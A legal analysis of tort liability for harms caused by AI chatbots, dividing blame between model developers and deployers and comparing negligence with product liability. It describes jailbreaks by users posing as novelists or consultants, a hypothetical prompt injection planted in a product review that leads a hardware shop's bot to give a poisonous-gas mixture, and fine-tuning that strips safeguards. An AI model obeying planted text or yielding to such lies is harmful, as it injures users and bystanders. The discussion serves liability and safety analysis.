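The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes universal jailbreaks that testers found in every system they tested, so a successful jailbreak does not by itself show that a company was careless. But the institute also found that jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly described this as an increase from minutes to several hours. A company whose system fails within minutes cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that all systems fail eventually. It would need to explain why it could not have used better safeguards, perhaps because they were unavailable at the time or too expensive for a small business.

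A good result on one danger does not prove that the company took enough care over another. techUK, a trade association, noted in its summary of the institute's findings that protection varies substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse. A company might have excellent defences against weapons research and poor ones against stalking. A stalking victim's lawyer will ask why it did not use the same methods for both. Answering that weapons seemed worse is reasonable if money was short, but weak if adapting the filter would have cost little.

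Test results can also help a plaintiff prove factual cause. Fable 5.1 failed in 40 of every 100 difficult conversations about self-harm without instructions, and in 6 with them. If those 6 would also have failed without instructions, the instructions would have prevented 34 of the 40 failures, or 85 percent. A plaintiff whose conversation resembled the test could argue that instructions would more likely than not have prevented the failure. But the margins of error are wide. If the true failure rates were 26 percent without instructions and 13 percent with them, at the unfavourable ends of both ranges, the instructions would have prevented exactly half the failures, and the plaintiff needs more than half.

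The same reasoning can favour the company. OpenAI's confirmation policy cut unauthorised transactions by about 80 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 37 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A customer who lost money through Sol could probably show that the missing policy would have prevented the loss, but a customer of Astra probably could not without other evidence. An expert would still need to test the actual service, because published averages are weak evidence about one unusual conversation.

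Courts usually exclude improvements a company makes after an injury as proof of negligence, but a federal judge may admit them if the company disputes that the precaution was feasible. If OpenAI told a jury that nobody could have made ChatGPT respond better to distress, the plaintiff might be able to introduce ChatGPT's improvement between August and October 2025. OpenAI would be safer arguing that the methods were not yet known when the user was hurt.

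### A general assistant, a companion app and a shop's bot

Reasonable care requires different safeguards from different services, even if they rent the same model.

A company that deploys a general assistant cannot protect itself by limiting the assistant to one subject, because users bring every kind of request. But it can spread the cost of filters and specialist staff across many customers. It would find it hardest to defend failing to check whole conversations, because the sham novelist and the sham consultant can both make each message look innocent. It would also struggle to justify having no way to restrict a user after a credible complaint. It could more easily defend an assistant that is occasionally fooled by a plausible lie, since one that refused everyone who might be lying would be useless to the honest majority.

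A companion app for teenagers encourages long, emotional conversations with users who are more easily hurt. It needs age-appropriate limits on romantic and sexual role-play, a crisis response that still works after hundreds of messages, and controls on memory and session length. California's chatbot laws already require some of these safeguards, or soon will. A company might reasonably leave fiction about suicide largely unrestricted in an assistant for adults, but it has little reason to let a fourteen-year-old on a companion app continue such a story after he has said he wants to die. Launching a companion app without testing it in long conversations would be particularly hard to defend, because the company is selling long conversations. A company too small to pay for human review can disable persistent memory and open-ended role-play until it can afford reviewers.

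A shop's bot that answers questions about deliveries needs far fewer safeguards. Nobody would expect the shop to employ psychologists or study its customers' conversations for signs of violence. If a customer mentions suicide, a fixed message with a crisis number will usually be enough, and the shop can add one in minutes. The most important safeguards are limits on what the bot can discuss and what it can access. A bot that can see only the current customer's order cannot reveal anyone else's, even if someone tries to trick it. If the shop also lets the bot issue refunds or charge cards, it should cap the amounts and require confirmation outside the chat. A shop that connected a general-purpose model to its whole customer database would have trouble justifying that choice, because the bot doesn't need all that data to answer questions about deliveries.

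## How responsibility is divided between developer and deployer

Suppose a chain of hardware shops licenses a model for a chatbot that answers questions on its website. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the chatbot reads the shops' product reviews. The developer supplies a filter, on by default, that checks the text the chatbot reads for hidden instructions. The chain turns the filter off because it slows replies and blocks some genuine reviews. An outsider then plants an instruction in a review of a drain cleaner, and the chatbot tells a customer with a blocked sink to mix the cleaner with another product. The mixture gives off a poisonous gas that damages her lungs.

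The customer did nothing wrong, and she will probably never find the outsider. The retailer will blame the developer for selling it a model that follows strangers' instructions, and the developer will reply that the retailer switched off the protection. Both may be right, and one company's carelessness does not excuse the other's.

### What each company knows and controls

The developer controls the model's weights and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. The developer has probably tested the model against thousands of attacks, so it knows far better than any shop how often planted text succeeds. But it may not know that this business sells drain cleaner or that the bot reads reviews.

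The retailer knows both things. It also writes the bot's instructions, chooses which text and tools the bot can reach, and hears customers' complaints. It could have limited the bot's safety advice to the wording on manufacturers' labels. That would have cost little and might have protected the customer even with the filter off.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the Journal of Tort Law, lists factors for dividing liability in such cases, including each company's expertise, the stage at which a precaution is most efficient, the context in which the system operates, and how far each company took part in the outcome. Here, expertise counts against the developer and context against the retailer, because only the retailer knew that a wrong answer could poison someone. A jury would probably give the retailer the larger share of the blame, unless the developer had been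 vague about what the filter did.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The retailer might argue that the model, not the shop, gave the advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected a similar argument. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused because a web page that the chatbot had linked to ruled out claims after travel.

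Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. It had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

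The result in Moffatt is sensible, and the hardware chain should expect the same answer, but the ruling is weak authority. The tribunal decides small claims, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (Hedley, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal in effect inferred carelessness from a wrong answer. An American plaintiff cannot count on a court to do the same. Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI failed partly because he had no evidence of what a careful company would have done.

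Nobody had manipulated Air Canada's chatbot, and Moffatt did not sue its developer. A customer misled by a retailer's chatbot that an attacker had poisoned would be relying on it as innocently as Moffatt did, but the retailer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care against attackers. A passenger who tricked a chatbot into promising a free flight would lose, because reliance on a false statement must be reasonable.

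English judges may be more cautious. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found no English authority that an AI tool can make a statement on a company's behalf, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of its draft. The taskforce thought a court would be more likely to accept this if the company had presented the chatbot as its authorised representative. A chatbot that answers under a shop's own logo would probably meet that condition.

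### Liability of component suppliers

The customer may also want to sue the developer, especially if the retailer is short of money. Courts have long dealt with companies that supply parts for someone else's product. Under section 5 of the third Restatement's volume on product liability, the supplier is liable if the part was defective and the defect caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration produced a defect that hurt someone. Otherwise, the drafters thought it unfair and inefficient to make suppliers scrutinise products they had no role in developing.

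Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product, but a judge could apply this reasoning in an ordinary negligence case. Indiana's version should be easy to apply there, because the state's design claims already use a negligence standard.

In *Brewer v. PACCAR, Inc.* (2019), Chief Justice Rush of the Indiana Supreme Court considered safety features that a supplier had left out. A reversing truck had killed a construction foreman, Rickey Brewer. PACCAR had sold the truck's body and frame as a kit, and a haulage company, W&W Transport, had added the engine. The kit had a forty-foot blind spot behind it, but PACCAR fitted features such as a backup alarm only if a buyer asked for them.

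Rush held that a parts supplier has no duty to add safety features if buyers may configure the finished product in so many ways that the supplier cannot reasonably know whether or how to include them. If the part has only one foreseeable use, the supplier can avoid the duty by showing that the buyer declined the features or that the finished product is safe without them. PACCAR and W&W disagreed about whether PACCAR had offered the safety features, so the court reversed a judgment for PACCAR.

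The developer of a general-purpose model will argue that it cannot design for all its customers, who range from hospitals to hardware shops. That is a good reason to omit a warning about drain cleaner, but not a filter against planted instructions, which almost any bot that reads strangers' text needs. The developer's better argument is that it offered the filter and the retailer declined it. This relies on Rush's reasoning that the buyer is usually in the best position to decide which features its own environment requires.

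That argument depends on what the retailer understood. Rush relied on an earlier case in which the buyer had "knowingly rejected" a safer option. A haulage company can see that a truck has no rear window, but a retailer that unticks a box marked "enhanced input screening" may not realise that its bot can now follow instructions planted in a product review. If the developer's tests showed that planted instructions worked 3 percent of the time with screening on and 30 percent with it off, the developer should have put those figures beside the box.

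A safeguard is also of little use if the product cannot run with it switched on. *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp* (2001), by Justice Drowota of the Tennessee Supreme Court, concerned a worker at a microwave oven factory who lost three fingers and half his thumb when a colleague restarted the line while he was reaching into a metal press to remove scrap. The press, made by Komatsu, had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something interrupts it. But the factory's layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the curtain off.

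A federal trial judge ruled for Komatsu, partly because the factory had deactivated the curtain. An appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state recognised a special rule for component suppliers. Drowota answered that it did and adopted section 5, but did not decide whether Komatsu was liable. Another company had drawn up the layout to the factory's specifications. A developer would be in a weaker position than Komatsu if its own set-up guide told shops to let the bot read reviews, and its filter blocked so many genuine reviews that few shops could leave the filter on.

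Unlike a truck kit or a press, a hosted model stays with its developer. The developer can tell when the filter is off, and it could refuse to let any public-facing chatbot read outside text without one.

Under Section 5, a developer whose engineers help the retailer connect the bot may become a substantial participant, while one that only provides a password does not. The drafters reduced this awkward result by stating that technical advice alone does not amount to substantial participation. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, suggests that suppliers could require safety tests or content filters as a condition of using their models. A court that treated such a condition as participation in a defective design would discourage a useful precaution.

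### Google's position in *Garcia*

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Google asked to be dismissed from the case because it had neither made nor distributed the Character A.I. app. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused, holding that Megan Garcia had adequately alleged that Google was a component supplier. Garcia alleged that the defect was the humanlike manner of the app's underlying model, that the model had begun at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design. According to the complaint, Google's cloud service then supplied the specialised chips without which the app "wouldn't be a product." Her allegation that the app used technology similar to what Google had already made public would not have been enough on its own.

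The allegation about the model's origins is more persuasive than the one about the chips. If supplying computing power counted as substantial participation, cloud companies would have to examine the design of every chatbot they hosted, which is the burden section 5 is meant to avoid.

The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim requires substantial assistance and actual knowledge of the other company's wrongdoing, so ignoring warning signs is not enough. Google's internal research into the dangers of its model could support an inference that it knew the app was defective. The judge noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of businesses on standard terms would have a good argument against both knowledge and substantial assistance.

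The parties settled before anyone had to prove these allegations. No outsider had manipulated the characters, so the judge did not consider what a supplier must do about attacks that reach its model through a deployer's service.

### Joint liability, several liability and contribution

Suppose a jury values the customer's injuries at $1 million, including $400,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the retailer, 20 percent to the developer and 20 percent to the outsider. Under joint liability, which lawyers call "joint and several", she can collect the whole sum from either company. Under several liability, each company pays only its own share. California applies joint liability to economic losses, here the $400,000, and several liability to pain and suffering.

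| Rule | She collects if both companies can pay | She collects if only the developer can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| California's mixture | $880,000 | $520,000 |
| Several liability | $800,000 | $200,000 |

The two lower rows assume that the jury may assign fault to the outsider, which some states do not allow when the outsider acted deliberately.

The choice between several and joint liability matters most when the retailer is bankrupt. Several liability then leaves the customer with most of the loss, while joint liability makes the developer pay for the retailer's carelessness as well as its own. That is hard on a developer with a fifth of the fault, but the customer has no fault at all, and the developer chose to do business with the retailer. Some states compromise, such as Texas, where a defendant generally has to pay the whole sum only if its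 share of the fault exceeds 50 percent.

A company that pays more than its share can usually seek contribution from the others. Suppose the developer pays the full $1 million and a court divides the missing outsider's share between the two companies in proportion to their fault. The developer could then recover $750,000 from the retailer, if the retailer could pay.

Settlements complicate the division of responsibility. In the *Brewer* litigation, Indiana's Court of Appeals thought a jury could divide responsibility between the truck's supplier and its assembler, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Reversal*, but the state's Supreme Court vacated that opinion when it took the case. The foreman's widow settled with W&W and the driver, leaving PACCAR as the only defendant. In a state with several liability, such as Indiana, the remaining company has a strong incentive to blame the one that settled.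 If the jury assigns the settling company a share of the damages larger than its settlement, the plaintiff bears the difference.

She may also struggle to find out which company made the mistake, since the companies hold most of the evidence. Mozilla (2025) summarises a report it commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila on this "problem of many hands". The report proposes that companies along the chain share liability if they were at fault, and that courts ease or shift the burden of proof and give injured people better access to evidence. In the hardware case, the retailer might have to produce its records of why it turned off the filter, and the developer its test results.

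### Contracts between the companies

The licence agreement may change who finally bears the loss through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the retailer has agreed to indemnify the developer against all claims over the bot, it may owe the developer the full $1 million instead of $750,000. A developer might instead promise to cover claims against the retailer as long as the retailer leaves the filters on. In 2023 Microsoft attached a similar condition to its promise to cover copyright claims against business customers. Such a condition gives the retailer a financial reason to keep a filter it finds annoying.

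None of this binds the injured customer, who did not sign the licence. She can still sue either company, and the indemnity affects only what they owe each other afterwards. It protects the developer only to the extent that the deployer can pay, so a developer that relies on indemnities from start-ups would be wise to require insurance too.

According to HSF Kramer, the UK taskforce's draft described the chain of contracts as the most important framework in many commercial situations and suggested that negligence cases might be rare. This is plausible when a retailer loses sales because its chatbot breaks down, but much less so for the retailer's customers, who have no contract with the developer.

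European Union law will limit these arrangements further. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* explains that the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but a company's responsibility depends on its position in the value chain. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If several companies are liable under it for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them, and the companies cannot use a contract to avoid their liability to that person.

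### Fine-tuned models

A deployer takes on more responsibility if it changes the model. It might do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as answering questions about a shop's products. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that such changes can increase risk by making the model more capable or weakening its safety features, even if nobody intends this.

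Fine-tuning a model can weaken its safeguards. In a 2023 experiment, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Training on harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore needs to repeat the safety tests, because the developer's published scores apply only to the original model.

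Ramakrishnan imagines a university that takes a copy of a developer's model and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient who is misdiagnosed as a result. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may properly be liable, but not the developer, unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. That seems right when the university controls its own copy. But if the university fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers, the developer can test the altered model and withdraw it. A developer that let customers remove its safeguards for 20 cents without checking the result would be much harder to excuse.

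### Openly released models

If the hardware chain downloads an openly released model and runs it on its own computers, the developer cannot see the planted review, correct the model or suspend the bot, so any carelessness on the developer's part must have come before the release. The customer could ask whether the developer tested the model, whether it considered how easily others could remove the safeguards, and whether it should have released the model to a smaller group first. The chain's share of the blame would probably grow, since it is the only company that can monitor the bot.

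Open release is not careless in itself. Ramakrishnan notes that it lets independent researchers examine a model's inner workings and may keep a few large companies from controlling the technology. A jury should weigh these benefits against the risks. But the developer cannot correct copies that other people already have, so it has more reason to look for dangerous behaviour, such as encouraging suicidal users, before release.

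### Whether only the builders of applications should be liable

In June 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that the law should hold companies liable for specific applications built for particular customers, not for the general-purpose models inside them. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers responsible for every harmful use, they would stop making useful motors.

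Ng's comparison of AI developers to motor makers is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse, and the rule on component suppliers already reflects it. It is a much weaker reason to exempt developers from negligence. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a motor maker cannot design a motor that won't work in a bomb. A deployer that rents a model usually cannot do that training itself. A complete exemption would also protect AI developers more than motor makers, who are liable if a defective motor catches fire.

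Ramakrishnan considers a complete exemption for developers indefensible as a reading of the law and as policy. But he accepts that courts may often need to limit the developer's duty, because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot easily foresee every misuse or insure against it.

The exemption would also affect the current lawsuits less than it first appears. ChatGPT is a specific service for the public, so OpenAI could be liable for it even on Ng's view. The exemption would mainly benefit developers that rent models to other businesses or publish the weights.

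Legislators could settle some of this in advance. Williams and colleagues, who focus on the EU and the UK, consider imposing duties, such as testing for new dangerous abilities, on companies that modify models. But these companies are numerous and varied, and they may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks. Legislators could instead require the original developer to restrict what others can change. The developer cannot predict every modification, however, and might forbid useful ones. A lighter approach is to clarify how tort law applies and publish voluntary guidance.

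Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone in the AI supply chain. They also want any regulation of the original developers to cover the risks of modification, with narrow duties for downstream companies that can still raise the danger to an unacceptable level. These proposals do not cover businesses that use a model without modifying it. The hardware retailer did not change the model's weights, so it might fall outside such rules even though it exposed its customers to the attack by turning off the filter. In a negligence case, the jury would only have to decide whether turning off the filter was careless, not whether the retailer had modified the model.

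## How product liability differs from negligence

The jury in a negligence case judges how the company acted, while the jury in a product liability case judges the product it sold. Suppose a deployer hires good testers and fixes everything they find, but its chatbot still plans burglaries for anyone who claims to be a locksmith. The testing helps the company defend itself against a negligence claim, but the chatbot still has the flaw, so a burglary victim who loses that claim could still win in product liability.

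Injured people often sue for both negligence and product liability. Zane Shamblin's parents, who blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide in 2025, allege negligence and a defective design, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). But product liability is often less strict than its reputation suggests, and a court may decide that a chatbot is not a product.

### The three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The seller is liable for the defect even if the seller took every possible precaution. In *Escola v. Coca Cola* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court upheld her verdict because a jury could infer negligence from the explosion, but Justice Roger Traynor would have held the company liable even if it had not been negligent. He argued that manufacturers can anticipate and insure against such hazards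 better than the public can, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. The court adopted strict liability in 1963.

Chatbots rarely have manufacturing defects, a category that Ramakrishnan notes courts generally reserve for flaws in a particular item. A server that loaded a corrupted copy of the model's weights might count, but a model's tendency to be fooled by users who pretend to be novelists would not, because every copy has it.

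A design defect affects the whole product line. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to Ayanian, the Raines argue that ChatGPT is defective under this test. The test is strict in theory, because it doesn't matter how careful the company was. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe the design should be. Most parents would expect a homework helper not to encourage suicide, but hardly anyone has a settled expectation about how many lies from a user a chatbot's safeguards should withstand.

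Courts assess more technical designs with the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's benefits against its risks. The jury considers how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. The test is close to the modern version of the Hand test. Under the third Restatement, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is much like proving negligence.

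California's version is stricter. Once the plaintiff proves that the design was a substantial factor in causing her harm, the company must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the jury may also use hindsight to judge how dangerous the design was.

The remaining category is failure to warn. This claim is also close to negligence because, in California, a company is liable only for failing to warn of risks that it knew about or that the best available science could have revealed. The claim can still be useful to a parent. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the mother had not claimed to read software warnings or monitor her son's use of technology. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that she did not have to claim either. At that stage, it was enough for her to say that she would have stopped him from using the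 app if she had known its dangers.

### Foreseeable misuse

A design that is safe only when people use it as the maker intended may still be defective. In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), a teenager poured cologne on a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Maryland's highest court ruled for the friend on her claim that the company had failed to warn of the fire risk, because the company could foresee that cologne might come near a flame, even if it had not imagined this particular use.

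The choice of test can matter when someone misuses a product. Adults know that a child can start a fire with a cigarette lighter, so a lighter without a child-resistant mechanism is about as safe as they expect. In *Perkins v. Wilkinson Sword* (1998), the Ohio Supreme Court still held that such a lighter could be defective under the risk-utility test. People also know that chatbots can sometimes be tricked, so a plaintiff will often do better to argue that a filter would have been worth its cost than that the chatbot was less safe than people expected.

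Under California's jury instruction No. 1245, a company that raises misuse as a defense must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. An ordinary jailbreak is probably too predictable to meet that test.

Courts are more reluctant to blame a product's design for a deliberate crime. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, victims sued companies that made the fertiliser in the bomb, arguing that additives would have made it harder to detonate. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit. The court applied a consumer-expectations test and found that the fertiliser was no more dangerous than its ordinary consumer, a farmer, would expect.

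That reasoning would weaken the claim of the woman in pattern B, because the sham consultant is the consumer and the chatbot gave him exactly what he wanted. Her lawyer can answer that a deployer, unlike a fertiliser maker, still controls its product when the customer misuses it. The Georgia Supreme Court's decision in *Maynard*, which let an injured driver sue over the design of Snapchat's speed filter, also supports her.

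### What the victim in pattern B must prove

The man's former partner may still have a product claim even though she did not buy or use the chatbot, because California and Florida both extend strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders. The table compares her negligence claim with a design-defect claim under the risk-utility test.

| Issue | Negligence | Design defect |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Did the company owe her a duty of care? | Is the chatbot a product? |
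| What was wrong | The company took less care than a reasonable company would have | The design's risks outweighed its benefits |
| Who must prove it | She must | In California, the company must prove the opposite; under the third Restatement, she must prove that a safer design was reasonable |
| Cause | Better care would probably have prevented the assault | The design was a substantial factor in the assault |
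| An employee ignored an alert about the man | Strong evidence for her | Mostly irrelevant |

If nobody at the company could reasonably have discovered that a user could get past the chatbot's safeguards by claiming to test building security, the plaintiff's negligence claim would probably fail. A California jury could still find the design defective if, judged in hindsight, its dangers outweighed its benefits and a safer design had been feasible.

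The result could be the opposite if the chatbot worked as well as anyone could expect and flagged the conversation, but a reviewer closed the alert without reading it. The woman would then have a good negligence claim but almost no product liability claim. Ramakrishnan points out that if only people can do the necessary monitoring, their failure to do it is not a flaw in the model's design.

He makes a similar point about testing. Nobody designs a model's weights directly, so asking jurors about "an alternative design" may confuse them if the developer's mistake was to test too little. Asking how much testing a careful company would have done is simpler.

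A plaintiff who brings both claims should keep them distinct. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find a vehicle's design sound and also find the company negligent in designing it. The woman would be wise to base at least part of her negligence claim on something other than design, such as the unread alert, so that the claim can survive if the jury finds no design defect.

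### Whether a chatbot is a product

The third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, also count if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Services do not count, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), for example, a federal court rejected a product liability claim by a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

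#### The app and the ideas in it

Judge Conway applied these rules to Character.AI in *Garcia*. Some of the mother's allegations concerned what the characters said about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app's design, including its failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and its characters' human mannerisms. The judge relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court treated a ride-hailing app as a product because the plaintiff objected to the app distracting a driver, not to any idea expressed in it. She likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." The order answered the question at least for the motion to dismiss, although Mondaq described it as still open after the ruling.

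The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. The judge observed that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But almost any harmful reply is possible only because nobody designed the system to block it, so by that reasoning the exclusion for ideas would exclude very little. A stricter judge might go too far the other way and treat every reply as an idea, which would limit the product claim to complaints about age checks and buttons.

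A better test might be whether the plaintiff can describe the missing safeguard without asking the jury to condemn an idea. The woman in pattern B can, because she wants a system that stops helping a customer who asks for a way into a particular building, regardless of what it says about burglary in general. Mathias Habib's family would find this harder because they object partly to the philosophy that ChatGPT discussed with him. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The family would do better to focus on the lack of a safeguard for a distressed fifteen-year-old.

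#### The California courts

In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court held that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were not products. She reasoned that they were neither tangible nor analogous to tangible goods, and that their necessary functions were hard to define, which made it difficult to weigh the risks of their designs against the benefits. She also found that the companies' dealings with users were better understood as a course of conduct carried out through algorithms. She thought negligence was a more flexible way to deal with the alleged harm and let the negligence claim proceed.

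Each of these reasons applies at least partly to chatbots. A general assistant's necessary functions are even harder to define than a social network's, although a companion app's are easier. A deployer that adjusts its safeguards every week and suspends accounts also engages in a continuing course of conduct. But because a chatbot composes its own replies, a harmful reply is easier to trace to something the company built than a harmful post on a social network is.

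Judge Kuhl also explained that courts created product liability because consumers often had no contract with the manufacturer and struggled to prove negligence inside a factory. A chatbot's user normally has a contract with the deployer, and a full record of the conversation may survive. These facts don't help the woman in pattern B much, because she has no contract and the company holds the logs.

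The plaintiffs won despite the ruling. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that had harmed a young user, identified as K.G.M. SCOCAblog reports that the jury never considered product liability because the court had already rejected those claims. The verdict suggests that plaintiffs can win a technology case without product liability, but it does not show how a jury would treat someone who deliberately defeated a chatbot's safeguards.

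Other judges have disagreed with Judge Kuhl. In 2023, a federal court hearing parallel social media cases declined to classify whole platforms but treated particular functions as products. *Neville v. Snap* is closer to pattern B because it involves other people's crimes. Families alleged that Snapchat's design had foreseeably led to the deaths of minors who bought fentanyl from other users. In a preliminary ruling, the judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed. Outside California, the Missouri Court of Appeals held in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) that a ride-hailing app was a product.

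SCOCAblog argues that an app is as much a product as a hammer. A hammer is the same product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and a platform's underlying software is the same for everyone, even if each user sees different content. The comparison fits a filter or a memory feature well, but it poorly describes the work of employees who read alerts and decide appeals. Courts could treat the software as a product and judge the employees' work under negligence, much as they distinguish a defective scalpel from a careless surgeon.

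The question was still open in the San Francisco cases against OpenAI at the start of December 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that the number of suits could reach 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026).

### What product liability misses

Product liability covers only things that a company sells or otherwise distributes. Ramakrishnan gives several examples of harm outside its reach, even if AI models are products:

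- **Theft:** An employee steals a poorly protected model and uses it to kill people. The developer never distributed it.
- **Free release:** A developer publishes a model's weights without any commercial motive, and the model induces a teenager to harm himself. If the developer gave the model away to promote its business, product liability might apply.
- **Internal use:** A developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The model confirms a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks him.

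Negligence can cover all three. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), for instance, the Florida Supreme Court held that those who possessed anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

The internal-use example is relevant to pattern D, in which a company runs a bot on a social network and the bot posts a woman's address. The company has not necessarily supplied the bot to her or to the people who read the posts, so a court might decide that it was using the bot rather than distributing it. An airline could similarly argue that it sells flights and merely uses a chatbot to answer questions about them.

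Courts could interpret "distribution" broadly enough to include free releases, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Because product liability can reach everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who put a downloaded model into a free app could then be liable for defects that the developer had created.

### Malfunctions as evidence of negligence

In many states, product liability law lets a plaintiff whose product obviously malfunctioned get to a jury without identifying the exact defect. If a new car's steering wheel comes off on the motorway, jurors can infer that something was wrong with the car. Ramakrishnan wants to bring this advantage into negligence law, which already has a similar doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, which the court applied to the exploding bottle in *Escola*.

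Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction by an AI model should be enough to get a negligence claim to the jury, even without expert testimony or other evidence of breach. The jury could then find the developer negligent but would not have to. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care.

He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it behaves much as a human agent would and its conduct would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of third parties. In his view, both definitions cover a model that encourages suicide or confirms a user's obvious delusion that his family wants to murder him.

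The proposal would help people who cannot find an expert. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and some probably still own shares. Independent testers often depend on the same companies for access. One objection is that plaintiffs who need less evidence will uncover less about how companies manage risks. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else. Plaintiffs will also continue to want damaging evidence, because it makes a jury more likely to find for them.

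#### Whether a jailbroken answer is a malfunction

Ramakrishnan's main examples do not involve deception. In pattern B, the model gave a plan to someone who had lied about his job. A human security expert fooled by a convincing lie would not ordinarily be committing a crime, so the plan would not count as a malfunction under the first definition. If the man had also written that he wanted to frighten his former partner, a human expert who helped him might well be an accomplice, in which case the plan would count as a malfunction.

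The definition based on safety expectations is harder to apply. The woman can reasonably expect a public chatbot not to help a stranger break into her building, but not that every lie told to it will fail, because government testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

Inferring negligence from a malfunction is fair only if the malfunction makes negligence much more likely, so the ease of the jailbreak should matter. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and a one-line lie works on 60 percent of the careless companies' chatbots but only 2 percent of the others. If the lie works on a company's chatbot, the chance that the company was careless rises from 50 to about 97 percent. Now suppose a difficult attack works on 90 percent of the careless companies' chatbots and 80 percent of the others. If that attack works, the chance rises only to about 53 percent.

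A court could therefore treat it as a malfunction when a chatbot complies with a crude or transparent lie, and require other evidence of breach when the attack is sophisticated. The plaintiff would still need to show which kind of attack occurred, but the transcript and a few reruns of the conversation may be enough.

The doctrine fits cases of planted instructions better. The customer who asked a hardware shop's chatbot about a blocked sink and got a stranger's recipe for poisonous gas did nothing unusual, and the reply violated her most basic expectation. She should not have to explain how the attack worked before a jury hears her case. However, Ramakrishnan's proposal concerns developers, and in this example the retailer had switched off the filter. A court would need to decide which company to hold the malfunction against, perhaps by making both explain what they had done.

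### The European Union's directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026, and settles much of what American courts are still deciding. It covers software used over the internet, and a deployer that puts its own name on a chatbot can count as the manufacturer.

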